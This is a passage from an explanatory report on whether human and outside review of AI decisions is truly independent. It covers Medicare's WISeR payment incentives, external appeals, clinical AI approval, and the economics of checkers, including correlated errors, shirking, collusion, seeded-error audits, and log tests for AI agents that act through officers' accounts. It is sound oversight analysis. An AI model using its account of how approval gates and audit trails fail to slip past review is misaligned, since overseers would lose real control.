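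These clinicians work for the companies, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. Applicants had to show that their ownership created no clear conflict of interest, have members of their governing body disclose financial interests regularly, and have a process for resolving other conflicts. The list of requirements does not mention the clinicians' pay or whom they report to.

The companies' decisions are effectively final unless someone appeals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that WISeR binds Medicare's regular regional contractors to those decisions. CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert.

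CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how CMS calculates a company's payment for a refused advance request. CMS starts with the average Medicare payment associated with the service in that area, reduces it by the percentage of claims that regional contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary, and takes 25% of the remainder. It then adjusts that amount for quality. A company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points receives the full amount, one with 60% to 84% receives 95% of it, and one with less than 60% receives 90%.

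If the average payment is $10,000 and the regional contractors used to refuse 3% of claims, a refusal that stands earns the company $2,425 at full quality, while an approval earns nothing. Before the programme started, Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) warned that companies paid this way might act as "modern-day bounty hunters".

CMS answers the objection in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* by listing its safeguards: clinician review, audits, quality scores, a limit on repeat payments, and repayment after successful appeals.

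The quality adjustment is too small to have much effect by itself. In the example, a company with the worst score loses about $240 per refusal. It could make up the loss by adding 12 refusals to every 100, if nobody overturned them.

The limit on repeat payments is more useful. A doctor may resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company pays to process each attempt but can earn only one payment for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days, and it earns nothing if it approves a resubmission in that time. The company therefore loses money on a wrong refusal if the doctor persists, but profits if the doctor gives up.

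Repayment after an appeal has a similar weakness. DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only if the doctor goes ahead with the treatment and submits a claim. The doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. Many patients presumably then decide against a $10,000 procedure, and without a claim there is nothing to appeal, so the company keeps its fee.

WISeR also lets doctors skip review for at least a year if they submit at least 10 requests and have 90% of them approved. CMS intended this to spare careful doctors the paperwork, but a company that readily approves a doctor's requests will also lose the chance to earn money from that doctor.

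The strength of the arrangement therefore depends on CMS's audits, because only an audit can find a wrong refusal that nobody contests. CMS says it will regularly check whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria. A high rate of improper decisions lowers a company's quality score and may lead CMS to demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove the company from the programme. If the audits sample enough refusals to find the wrong ones, those sanctions could cost a company far more than the quality adjustment.

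CMS has already used some of these powers. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor because its online portal was late. Most of the complaints concerned delays and missing paperwork, which CMS could identify without reopening a medical file. Only the letter to the Washington State contractor mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

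The public learned of the letters because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) found widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm, in an earlier batch of records. Hanson notes that the later letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

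CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. Doctors in original Medicare earn more when they provide more services, and some of the selected procedures have little proven benefit. The Federal Register (2025) notice that launched WISeR cites an earlier programme of advance approval for routine ambulance trips, which cut spending without harming quality or access. But regional contractors reviewed those trips, and they earned nothing extra by refusing them. The ambulance results therefore support advance review in general but are weak evidence for paying reviewers to refuse.

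GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the WISeR notice to Congress before it took effect, and in July the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A temporary spending law funds the programme until 11 December 2026.

### Appeals to an outside reviewer

Most privately insured patients can seek external review if their insurer refuses coverage on medical grounds and upholds the refusal on appeal. An independent review organisation (IRO), a company that supplies physicians for this purpose, re-examines the case. If the IRO decides for the patient, the insurer must pay.

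The federal standards for state-run reviews, also in section 147.136 of the regulation on appeals, come much closer to securing independence than the rules on insurers' own physicians. An independent review organization (IRO) may not own, or be owned by, an insurer or a trade association of insurers or care providers. Neither the IRO nor the physician it assigns may have a material professional, family or financial conflict of interest with the insurer, the patient, the treating doctor or the maker of the treatment. Illinois law has similar prohibitions. The federal standards also require IROs to be accredited. The state or another independent party must assign each case to an IRO at random, by rotation or by a similarly impartial method, and neither the insurer nor the patient may choose the IRO.

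Who chooses the IRO for each case matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose two accredited IROs differ in medical outlook, so that one overturns 30% of refusals and the other 50%. An insurer has 1,000 appeals a year, and each overturned refusal costs it $20,000. If the insurer can choose, it saves $4 million a year by sending every case to the first IRO instead of the second. The second loses the work and may close, which leaves patients with the stricter reviewers even though no physician has changed an opinion. To stay in business, its managers have a reason to hire stricter physicians or discourage generous ones. A ban on paying for particular outcomes would not prevent any of this, because the insurer pays both firms the same fee per case. Random assignment by the state does, since each IRO receives its share of cases however often it overturns refusals.

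States and the District of Columbia differ in how they assign cases to independent review organizations (IROs) and handle conflicts of interest. Under the D.C. Code, the regulator assigns appeals at random and can withhold a case from an IRO that has a conflict. Each IRO must give the regulator a current list of its business arrangements with insurers and care providers. In Oregon, the state tells the insurer which IRO has been selected, and an insurer or patient who knows of a conflict must send the state evidence, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *External review*. Under the Washington Administrative Code, the insurer assigns the case but must follow the order of a state registry unless there is a conflict of interest.

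Employers that fund their own plans generally use a looser federal process. According to Reinhart's *Health Care Reform*, the plan must contract with at least three accredited IROs and assign cases among them by rotation or at random, and no IRO may receive a financial incentive for supporting refusals. The plan cannot steer a particular case, but it chooses the firms and decides whether to renew their contracts, so over several years it could replace those that overturn refusals more often. CMS lets insurers without a suitable state process choose between this arrangement and one that the federal health department runs.

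| Arrangement | Who selects the IROs | Who assigns a case | What the insurer or plan can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State draws at random (D.C., Oregon) | State | State | Other work it buys from the IROs |
| State registry (Washington State) | State | Insurer, in the registry's order | Other work, and claims of conflict that let it skip an IRO |
| Federal process with private contracts | Plan | Plan, by rotation or at random | Which IROs gain and keep a contract |
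| Process run by the federal health department | Federal government | Federal government | Very little |

IROs' work outside external review can be substantial. NAIRO, a trade group of 19 review companies, describes its members' reviews as central to both internal and external appeals. An insurer that buys help with internal appeals from an IRO is a customer the IRO will not want to lose, even if the state assigns the external cases. D.C.'s regulator can use the district's list of business arrangements to identify such relationships, but it still has to judge when one amounts to a material conflict.

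Regulators delegate much of the checking to accreditors. Under Iowa law, an IRO with suitable private accreditation is presumed to meet the state's standards. URAC accredits all of NAIRO's members, so a weakness in its inspections could affect many states at once. A state that finds a breach can stop assigning cases to the IRO or remove it from the approved list. The US Department of Labor is the main enforcer for employers' own plans, but it does not approve or assign the reviewers.

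The external physician normally sees the insurer's conclusion but is not bound by it. In the federal process, the file also includes the insurer's clinical criteria, which the physician must consider unless they conflict with the law or the plan's terms. If the stroke patient lost coverage because of an outdated criterion, a physician with no tie to the insurer might still apply it. The conflict-of-interest rules protect organisational and financial independence well, but they do little to keep reviewers from repeating the insurer's errors.

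External review also depends on someone asking for it. Medicare Advantage rules partly address this by requiring a plan that upholds its refusal after a patient appeals to send the case to an outside reviewer under contract to CMS. The patient does not have to appeal a second time.

### Approval of clinical AI products

Doctors and hospitals also use AI to diagnose patients and choose treatments. Most outside review of this AI happens before it goes on sale, and covers the product rather than any patient's case.

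In the EU, a company that sells AI software for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to assess products. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* finds that most AI laws, by contrast, make outside checkers optional and that mandatory audits are rare.

The EU tightened its rules on notified bodies in 2017, after a scandal over faulty breast implants. A notified body may not design, make or sell the devices it assesses, or advise their manufacturers. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the results of assessments, and a lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

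However, the manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. By law, it may not apply to two bodies at once and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused, but it can still apply first to the body it expects to be most lenient. A patient's external appeal in Oregon is better protected from this commercial pressure than the certification of a diagnostic system that may affect thousands of patients.

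The checks on notified bodies themselves are stronger. Before a national authority designates one, a joint team from the European Commission and other member states also examines it. The authority then monitors the body at least once a year, including on site, and reviews a sample of its assessments of manufacturers' files. If the body does not meet the requirements, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

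Langenbucher recommends using the notified-body system as a model for other firms that check AI. New firms in this market have little reputation to lose, so they may profit from giving clients overly favourable certificates. She prefers rules on accreditation, independence and transparency to making checkers strictly liable for their clients' failings, partly because terms such as "fairness" do not yet have settled technical meanings.

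In the United States, government employees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review medical devices, and the manufacturer pays the same fee whether the device passes or fails. For some lower-risk devices, a manufacturer can instead pay an accredited private reviewer, but the FDA makes the final decision. The agency can warn a company that sells an unapproved device, or ask a court to stop the sales.

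Two exemptions limit what software the FDA reviews. Software that supports administrative work, such as deciding eligibility for benefits, is not a medical device, so an insurer's coverage-review system generally does not need FDA review. Congress also exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Under this second exemption, the clinician is the safeguard, but the FDA does not check whether clinicians in a particular hospital have time to review the basis for recommendations, or whether they actually review it.

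### Hospitals that oversee themselves

A hospital that adopts an approved product must decide who will check its advice, and US law gives it little direction. Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* that it is unclear who in the United States should set the rules, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include AI companies, published guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up multidisciplinary AI governance committees, test models on their own patients' data and monitor them in use. These steps are sensible, and local testing could reveal that a system works poorly for a hospital's patients.

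But the guidance is voluntary and non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. CHAI expects each organisation to interpret it flexibly. The Joint Commission and CHAI also planned a voluntary certification for hospitals' use of AI, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*.

The hospital names the people responsible for monitoring its AI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the hospital may build its own monitoring system or hire vendors, including the company that supplies its electronic medical records. If that company also supplied the AI, it would be monitoring its own product.

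Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes sending patients home, and a doctor must approve each discharge. The doctor's department needs free beds, and the committee that oversees the AI reports to the executives who set the department's bed targets. State medical boards can discipline incompetent doctors, and courts can award damages to harmed patients, but neither routinely examines whether the doctor had the time and freedom to disagree with the AI. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals, but its AI guidance does not require an outsider to verify that the doctor or the committee is independent.

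From August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products such as many AI medical devices apply, European hospitals will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems. The overseers need not be independent of the managers who want the system used. The Act sets the same duty for lenders.

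## Why a second check can add less than it seems

Rules that have a payments officer or a physician check an AI system's decisions assume that the person will catch much of what the system misses. That assumption can fail even if everybody is honest and careful, because two checkers who make the same mistakes catch little more than one would. Reviewers may also leave the work to each other, or have reasons to please the people they review. Economists studied these problems long before banks used AI agents, and much of the theory is simple arithmetic.

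### How often both checks miss

Consider only the forged payment orders that reach the bank. The agent misses a share m₁ of them, and the officer, if shown the same orders, would miss a share m₂. The chance that both miss a given forgery is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the agent's misses do not help anyone predict the officer's, which is what error independence requires. For two checkers with equal miss rates, a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same forgeries.

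If the agent and the officer each miss 10% of forged orders, the agent passes 100 out of every 1,000. When the officer's errors are uncorrelated with the agent's (ρ = 0), the officer stops 90 of those 100, and the two checks together miss 1% of forgeries. When the correlation is 0.5, the officer stops only 45, and the two checks together miss 5.5%.

Seeing the agent's answer can be enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the officer copies the agent half the time and otherwise examines the order properly. The officer would still miss 10% of all 1,000 forgeries, because the agent also misses 10%. But only the 100 forgeries that the agent passed reach the officer, and copying the agent fails on every one of them. A bank that had measured the officer's miss rate on a general sample of forgeries would expect about 10 to get through, but 55 would.

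Shared data has a similar effect. Suppose that in 5% of forgeries the fraudster has altered the supplier file, which fools everyone who relies on it. Each checker still misses 10% overall, and their errors on the remaining forgeries are unrelated. Two checkers together then miss about 5.3%, and three miss about 5.0%, compared with 0.1% for three checkers whose errors are fully unrelated. The bank cannot get below 5% by adding people who consult the same file.

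Shared training is harder to see. If the bank trains new officers on cases that the agent has already labelled, the officers may learn to repeat its errors. Two AI systems can share training data even if different companies built them, and researchers have found that different models often make the same mistakes.

Even checkers who have nothing in common make somewhat correlated errors, because some forgeries are harder to spot than others. If each checker misses 2% of crude forgeries and 18% of skilful ones, and the two types are equally common, each misses 10% on average. About 1.6% of all forgeries get past both checkers, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated.

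A reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the AI agent's can be more useful than a more accurate reviewer whose errors are correlated with the agent's. If the agent misses 10% of forgeries, an officer who misses 30%, independently of the agent, reduces the share missed by both to 3%. With an officer who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, that share is 5.5%.

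### Which mistakes a gate reduces

Checkers also stop sound payments, and an extra approval gate stops more of them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared how often hierarchies and polyarchies accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can accept it. A payment process with an approval gate is a small hierarchy.

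The table assumes that each checker wrongly releases 10% of bad payments and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones, with unrelated errors.

| Arrangement | Bad payments released | Sound payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two checkers, either can approve | 19% | 1% |

If the bank receives 20 bad orders and 1,980 sound ones a month, two checks in series release a bad payment about once every five months and stop about 376 sound ones a month. A third check would prevent roughly two more bad releases a year but stop another 160 sound payments a month. That might be worthwhile if each payment is $2 million, but not if it is $200. Sah and Stiglitz derive the best number of checkers from this trade-off and the cost of each evaluation in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988).

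For the insurer, the effect on patients is the reverse, because the action awaiting approval is a refusal. The process is a hierarchy for refusals, since the insurer refuses care only if both the AI system and the physician would refuse it. That makes it a polyarchy for care, because the patient gets the treatment if either would grant it.

Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 requests for rehabilitation stays, of which 800 are medically necessary, and errs 10% of the time in each direction. It proposes to refuse 80 necessary stays and 180 unnecessary ones, and grants the other 20 unnecessary stays without review. A physician who reviews the proposed refusals with the same error rates, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's, approves 72 of the 80 necessary stays and leaves eight patients wrongly refused. The physician also mistakenly approves 18 unnecessary stays, so the insurer pays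 for 38 instead of 20. If the physician's wrongful refusals have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's, 44 patients are wrongly refused instead of eight.

This supports requiring a clinician for refusals but not for approvals, as California's law and Medicare's WISeR programme do. The extra check applies to refusals, where an error harms patients, and whoever pays for care bears the cost of extra leniency.

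Adding a second physician could strengthen or weaken this protection, depending on which decisions the second physician must approve, and an insurer could advertise either arrangement as review by two doctors. If a second physician also had to sign every refusal, the number of the 800 patients wrongly refused would fall from eight to less than one on average. If the second physician instead had to confirm every decision to overrule the system, the number would rise to about 15.

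### Why reviewers may stop looking

The calculations so far assume that each reviewer works as hard as they would alone. But a reviewer who knows that someone else will also check has less to gain from working carefully.

Suppose a proper examination takes $20 worth of a payments officer's time and effort, and letting a bad payment through would do $5,000 of damage to the officer's career. One payment in 100 is bad, and an examination catches 90% of bad payments. An officer working alone avoids an average of $45 in career damage by examining a payment (1% × 90% × $5,000), which is more than the $20 of effort.

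Now the bank requires a second officer, who faces the same costs and risks. If each is sure that the other examines every payment, the value of their own examination falls to $4.50, so neither examines any. But once one of them notices that the other has stopped, examining becomes worthwhile again. If they behave alike, each ends up examining about 62% of payments. Together they miss almost 20% of the bad ones, twice as many as a single officer would. They could avoid this by agreeing that one of them examines every payment, but then the second signature adds nothing.

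The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern about guards at nuclear sites. He argued that adding guards could reduce security through common-mode errors (one fault defeats several defences), shirking, and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel better protected). A bank overcompensates if it raises an agent's payment limits because two officers now sign. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The officers' example supports Bunn's caution, because the result depends on neither officer being able to see whether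 the other has done the work. A bank could avoid that result by giving them different tasks, such as having one check the invoice and the other telephone the supplier.

Pay can weaken a review even when there is only one reviewer. If an outside firm earns $200,000 a year from the insurer it reviews, and an unwelcome finding lowers its chance of renewal from 90% to 70%, reporting that finding costs the firm $40,000 on average. This incentive exists even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the contract. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy in which factories no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors.

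Supervisors can also trade favours with the people they supervise. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) showed this with a model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent (in economics, someone who works for another). In a bank, these might be the board, the payments officer and the payments team. If the principal can observe every reward that passes between the other two, paying the supervisor a flat salary solves the problem, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

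Secret rewards can make a supervisor useless. In Tirole's example, a supervisor samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal has no other way to judge quality. The supervisor and worker do best by reporting few faults and sharing the benefit, so the principal might as well not hire a supervisor. Most such favours are not money, which could serve as evidence of a deal. Workers may spare a foreman strikes and complaints, and defence contractors give jobs to officials who have dealt with them. The principal often cannot object, because the contractor may say it hired the official for their talent.

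*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a form of collusion that looks much more like rubber-stamping, in which supervisors accept a reward for not looking instead of hiding what they find. An officer who does this has no concealed evidence for an auditor to discover. Threats can also replace rewards, since a head of payments who can block an officer's promotion does not need to offer favours. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models both corruption and intimidation of a monitor.

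According to Tirole, collusion is easier in long relationships because each side can repay favours later. This is a reason to rotate supervisors or bring in outsiders, though outside consultants are expensive and often have less access to information. Organisations can also restrict supervisors to impersonal rules, which are easy to enforce but prevent them from using what they know. A bank that limits its officers to a fixed checklist makes favouritism harder but also loses much of the human judgement it wanted from them.

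### When random re-checking works

A firm can instead re-check a random share of decisions and penalise reviewers who did not do their work. Let c be what it costs the reviewer to examine a case, q the chance of an honest re-check, and P the penalty. Let d be the amount by which skipping the examination raises the chance that a re-check leads to the penalty. A reviewer who cares only about these costs will examine the case if

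q × d × P ≥ c

If re-checks always exposed a skipped examination and never penalised a careful reviewer, d would be 1, and the chance of a re-check would have to be at least c/P. If an examination costs $20 and the penalty is $2,000, a firm would need to re-check only 1% of decisions. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, derives the same minimum, c/P, for the chance that the next monitor investigates honestly.

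In practice d may be tiny. If only 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, an officer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. If the bank re-checks only whether the decision was correct, it will rarely expose this officer. Since a careful officer catches 90% of the wrong proposals, skipping the examination raises the chance of an exposed mistake by 0.9 percentage points. Even if the bank re-checked every payment, the expected penalty for skipping would be $18, less than the $20 cost of the examination. The bank could raise the penalty, but it would then punish careful officers heavily for the few mistakes they make.

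Seeded errors largely solve this problem. An officer who approves without looking misses every planted forgery, while a careful officer misses 10% of them, so d rises to 0.9 for those cases. The bank then needs to plant about one forgery in every 90 cases, provided officers cannot tell which cases are planted.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains why ordinary pay schemes fail to motivate a reviewer to check. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie or to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not.

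The same scheme would work for a payments officer who needs $20 worth of effort to examine each case. Suppose one case in 20 is a planted forgery and, for simplicity, that the rest are sound and every examination is accurate. The bank pays the officer about $21 for each sound payment approved and $400 for each forgery caught. An officer who approves everything unread earns about $20 a case on average, and so does one who rejects everything. An officer who examines every case earns about $40 a case on average, or $20 after subtracting the effort. If the bank pays slightly more than these amounts, examining every case becomes the best choice.

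Rahman acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If whoever plants the forgeries tells the officer which cases are forged, both can avoid the work and the officer still gets paid. So neither the head of payments nor the engineers who run the agent should know which ones they are.

People also respond less predictably than these models suggest. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the rate of monitoring in a field experiment. A significant fraction of employees behaved like "rational cheaters", shirking more when they were less likely to be caught, but many others did not respond. Employees' responses were related to how they felt their employer treated them in general. A bank may therefore need to re-check some officers and waste money re-checking others, without knowing in advance which officers need it.

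### Who checks the last checker

The inequality depends on an honest re-check, which raises the question of who checks the reviewer. Hurwicz (2007) took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He held that enforcement is possible despite the seemingly endless chain of reviewers, since societies enforce many rules fairly well, and he offered several ways to end the chain.

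The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a different problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that audits can reassure people without giving them control. Auditors often examine a firm's systems for managing an activity rather than the activity itself, and firms respond by making those systems easy to audit. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics of the book with a model in which the audit trail helps to shape the organisation. For example, a bank that has to prove that humans review payments at an approval gate might build a screen that records a name, a time and a reason chosen from a menu. Officers would then learn to produce good records, whether or not they examined the payments. Any answer to the regress has to work even when everyone has learned to produce records this way.

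**Mutual checking.** Hurwicz describes three guards in a circle. The first protects the treasure, the second supervises the first, the third supervises the second, and the first also supervises the third. This arrangement needs no fourth guard, but Strulovici objects that it invites collusion because each guard has indirect control over their own monitor. If a bank's payments team, risk team and auditors all assessed one another, each would have a reason to be lenient, so three favourable reports would reassure the board but give it very little control.

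**Audit from above.** A chain of superiors avoids circularity, but Strulovici shows that money alone cannot keep its members honest. If an auditor discovers misconduct that carries a $10,000 fine, the officer responsible will pay up to $10,000 for silence, so the auditor's reward for reporting must be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the auditor to invent accusations, which only the threat of a heavy fine from the next monitor can deter. That monitor then needs a still larger reward to resist a bribe from the auditor. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, the rewards must eventually exceed any fixed budget.

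This result assumes that no monitor has ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can always strike a deal. Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. Hurwicz likewise relies on "intervenors", people with the integrity and power to correct the guards below them. He thinks such people are rare but do exist. A long chain of auditors may therefore be less useful than a short one that ends with somebody who has little to gain from a favourable verdict.

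The force of Power's objection depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who inspects 10,000 log entries may learn only that someone clicked each time. If 5% of an insurer's refusals are wrong, a competent auditor who rechecks 100 random refusals against the original hospital records will almost certainly find some of the errors. Random audits by a higher authority can provide control at a modest cost, but only if the auditor is willing to redo the reviewers' work.

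Self-interest can help supply that willingness. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and shared them with their supervisors. Higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced their own careers. Promoting auditors for well-documented findings might work similarly, but someone must be able to verify the findings, or auditors will have a reason to exaggerate them.

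Liability for wrong decisions gives a firm a reason to care about results, even if its records are perfect. But the amount it pays has to be larger when fewer mistakes come to light. If an insurer saves $30,000 by wrongly refusing a stay, and only one such refusal in 20 leads to a successful claim, it profits from wrong refusals unless each claim costs it at least $600,000. Liability therefore works better for the bank, whose customers usually notice missing money. If a firm can escape liability by showing that it followed a procedure, its cheapest defence is to keep good records, and liability no longer gives it a reason to care about results.

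In Hurwicz's account, the final guardians are voters, who can remove officials who tolerate corruption and who need no guard themselves. Patients and customers could play a similar part if they knew how often a firm's reviewers caught errors, but they would have to rely on what the firm published. A firm could easily manipulate its published override rate, for instance by having reviewers reject a few harmless proposals each week and approve them the next day. A much harder figure to fake would be the share of refusals that a state-assigned physician would overturn in a random sample that includes patients who never appealed.

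Each of these answers is weaker if all the checkers use the same records. In *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), Power warns that as firms increasingly run on algorithms, auditing must become algorithmic too, and may turn into one more app attached to the client's systems. The audit evidence would then no longer be independent of the firm. In the bank's case, an audit tool that read the altered supplier file would report that the agent and the officer had both acted correctly.

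## How auditors test whether a review is real and independent

Random re-checks keep a reviewer careful only if the person re-checking can tell whether the reviewer examined the case or just clicked "approve". Auditors can use structural tests, which cover whom the reviewer answers to, who pays them and which accounts they can use, and behavioural tests, which cover how the reviewer handles actual cases. Structural tests take little effort and can expose a dependent reviewer before anything goes wrong. But only behavioural tests can measure how many wrong proposals the reviewer lets through, most directly by planting known wrong proposals among the reviewer's cases.

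### Design and operation

Auditors call any step meant to prevent or detect errors a "control." They ask whether the control would work if people carried it out as prescribed (design effectiveness) and whether people do carry it out that way (operating effectiveness).

A bank's procedure might require the payments officer to phone the supplier on the number in the bank's files. If a fraudster has changed that number, the control fails even when the officer makes every call, because its design is flawed. If the procedure instead requires the officer to get the number from another source, but the officer skips the call on busy days, the design is sound and the failure is in operation.

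*The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026) applies this distinction to company policies that promise human review of AI output. It also distinguishes a working control from evidence that it worked. Loring and Baptista argue that for consequential decisions, a firm may need more than proof that someone's credentials appeared at the expected point in the workflow.

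The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* lists four ways to test whether a control operates, from weakest to strongest: asking people what they do (which is never enough by itself), watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again.

In *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), the PCAOB's staff warned auditors that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether a review is effective. They illustrated a better test with a company that has four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates differences above a set amount, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor first examines the review's design, including whether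 the set amount is low enough to catch errors that matter. The auditor then selects some of these reviews, obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the conclusions.

An auditor could test the payment gate the same way, by sampling approved payments and working through the prescribed checks with the invoice, payment history and screening results the officer had. If the officer approved a payment without comment even though the account number didn't match the invoice, the signature is little evidence of a real review.

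Under the alert, if a review relies on a report from a computer system, the auditor should also test whether the report is complete and accurate. This is especially important when an AI system writes the summary that the officer reads, because even a diligent officer may never learn what the summary left out. The auditor also cannot infer that a control works just because no errors have turned up elsewhere. If a quarter passes with no known errors at the payment gate, the officers may have been careful, the agent may have made few mistakes, or nobody may have discovered the bad payments yet.

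These standards cover only controls over financial reporting. An auditor would apply them to the payment gate if wrong payments could distort the bank's accounts. An auditor would seldom have reason to apply them to an insurer's refusals of care, although the methods would work there too.

### Tests of structure

An auditor can do most structural tests from documents and registers, without reopening a case.

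| Test | What the auditor examines | Independence tested | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Organisation charts, job descriptions, and who writes the reviewer's appraisal | Organisational | Informal pressure from outside the reporting line |
| Pay and targets | Contracts, bonus formulas, productivity targets, and each client's share of an outside reviewer's income | Financial | Favours or lost work that no contract mentions |
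| Conflict declarations | Declared interests, compared with payroll, supplier and company-ownership records | Financial | Interests that nobody declared and no register records |
| Appointment and dismissal | Who can hire, move or remove reviewers, and whom they have removed | Organisational and financial | Whether the remaining reviewers have learned to be agreeable |
| Access logs | The person behind each account that proposed or approved an action | Organisational, through segregation of duties | Whether the approver read anything |

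None of these tests covers error independence. Only the access log can provide evidence of informational independence, and only if it records when the AI system's answer appeared on the reviewer's screen.

Documents are more useful when the auditor compares them with events. For example, the bank's rules might protect officers from dismissal for rejecting payments. The auditor lists the officers who changed jobs last year and finds that the bank moved three of its ten officers, the three with the most rejections. If the bank had chosen three at random, the chance of picking these three would be 1 in 120. The bank could have an innocent reason, such as promoting its best reviewers, so the auditor would need to interview all three.

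The access-log test has become harder because AI agents can act through people's accounts. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. For each payment, list the account that proposed it and the account that approved it.
2. Trace both accounts to people. For an agent's account, this means the person who gave the agent its instructions for that payment, as well as the team that owns the agent.
3. Flag every payment with the same person on both sides of the gate.
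4. Look for approvals that the account's owner probably did not make, such as those made during the owner's holiday, from a server instead of the owner's computer, or every four seconds for an hour.
5. Find out who can edit the log, grant approval rights or lend them to someone else.

If the bank lets an agent log in as an officer, the log records both under one name, and auditors must infer in the fourth step which of them acted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends that agents not use shared credentials or those of the people they act for, and that each agent have its own lasting identity, linked to a named owner. A bank that follows this advice can find an agent's approvals with a simple search. But even a perfect log would not reveal that two officers had agreed to approve each other's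 payments without reading them.

An auditor should also check that a rejection stops the payment. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. The auditor can reject a harmless test payment and see whether it can still go through by another route.

### Time, workload and overrides

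The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has put many of these tests into an audit toolkit. UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* states that this involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. Under the ICO's *Human review*, firms should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI system and why. They should also give reviewers a manageable caseload, ensure they are independent and can influence senior decisions, and record their reporting lines. A written test plan should set out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and how far results may fall short of it.

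The ICO lets firms set the numbers, including how many cases are manageable. It lists "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information, only as an option. A firm could therefore meet the ICO's stated expectations without finding out how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

**Time per case** is the easiest behaviour to measure. If checking a payment requires a telephone call and an officer approves it in eight seconds, the officer did not make the call. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real review, since the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. The log is more informative if it also records which documents the officer opened and whether they opened them before the agent's recommendation appeared. Auditors can use this order to test informational independence, though a colleague might still have mentioned the recommendation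 to the officer.

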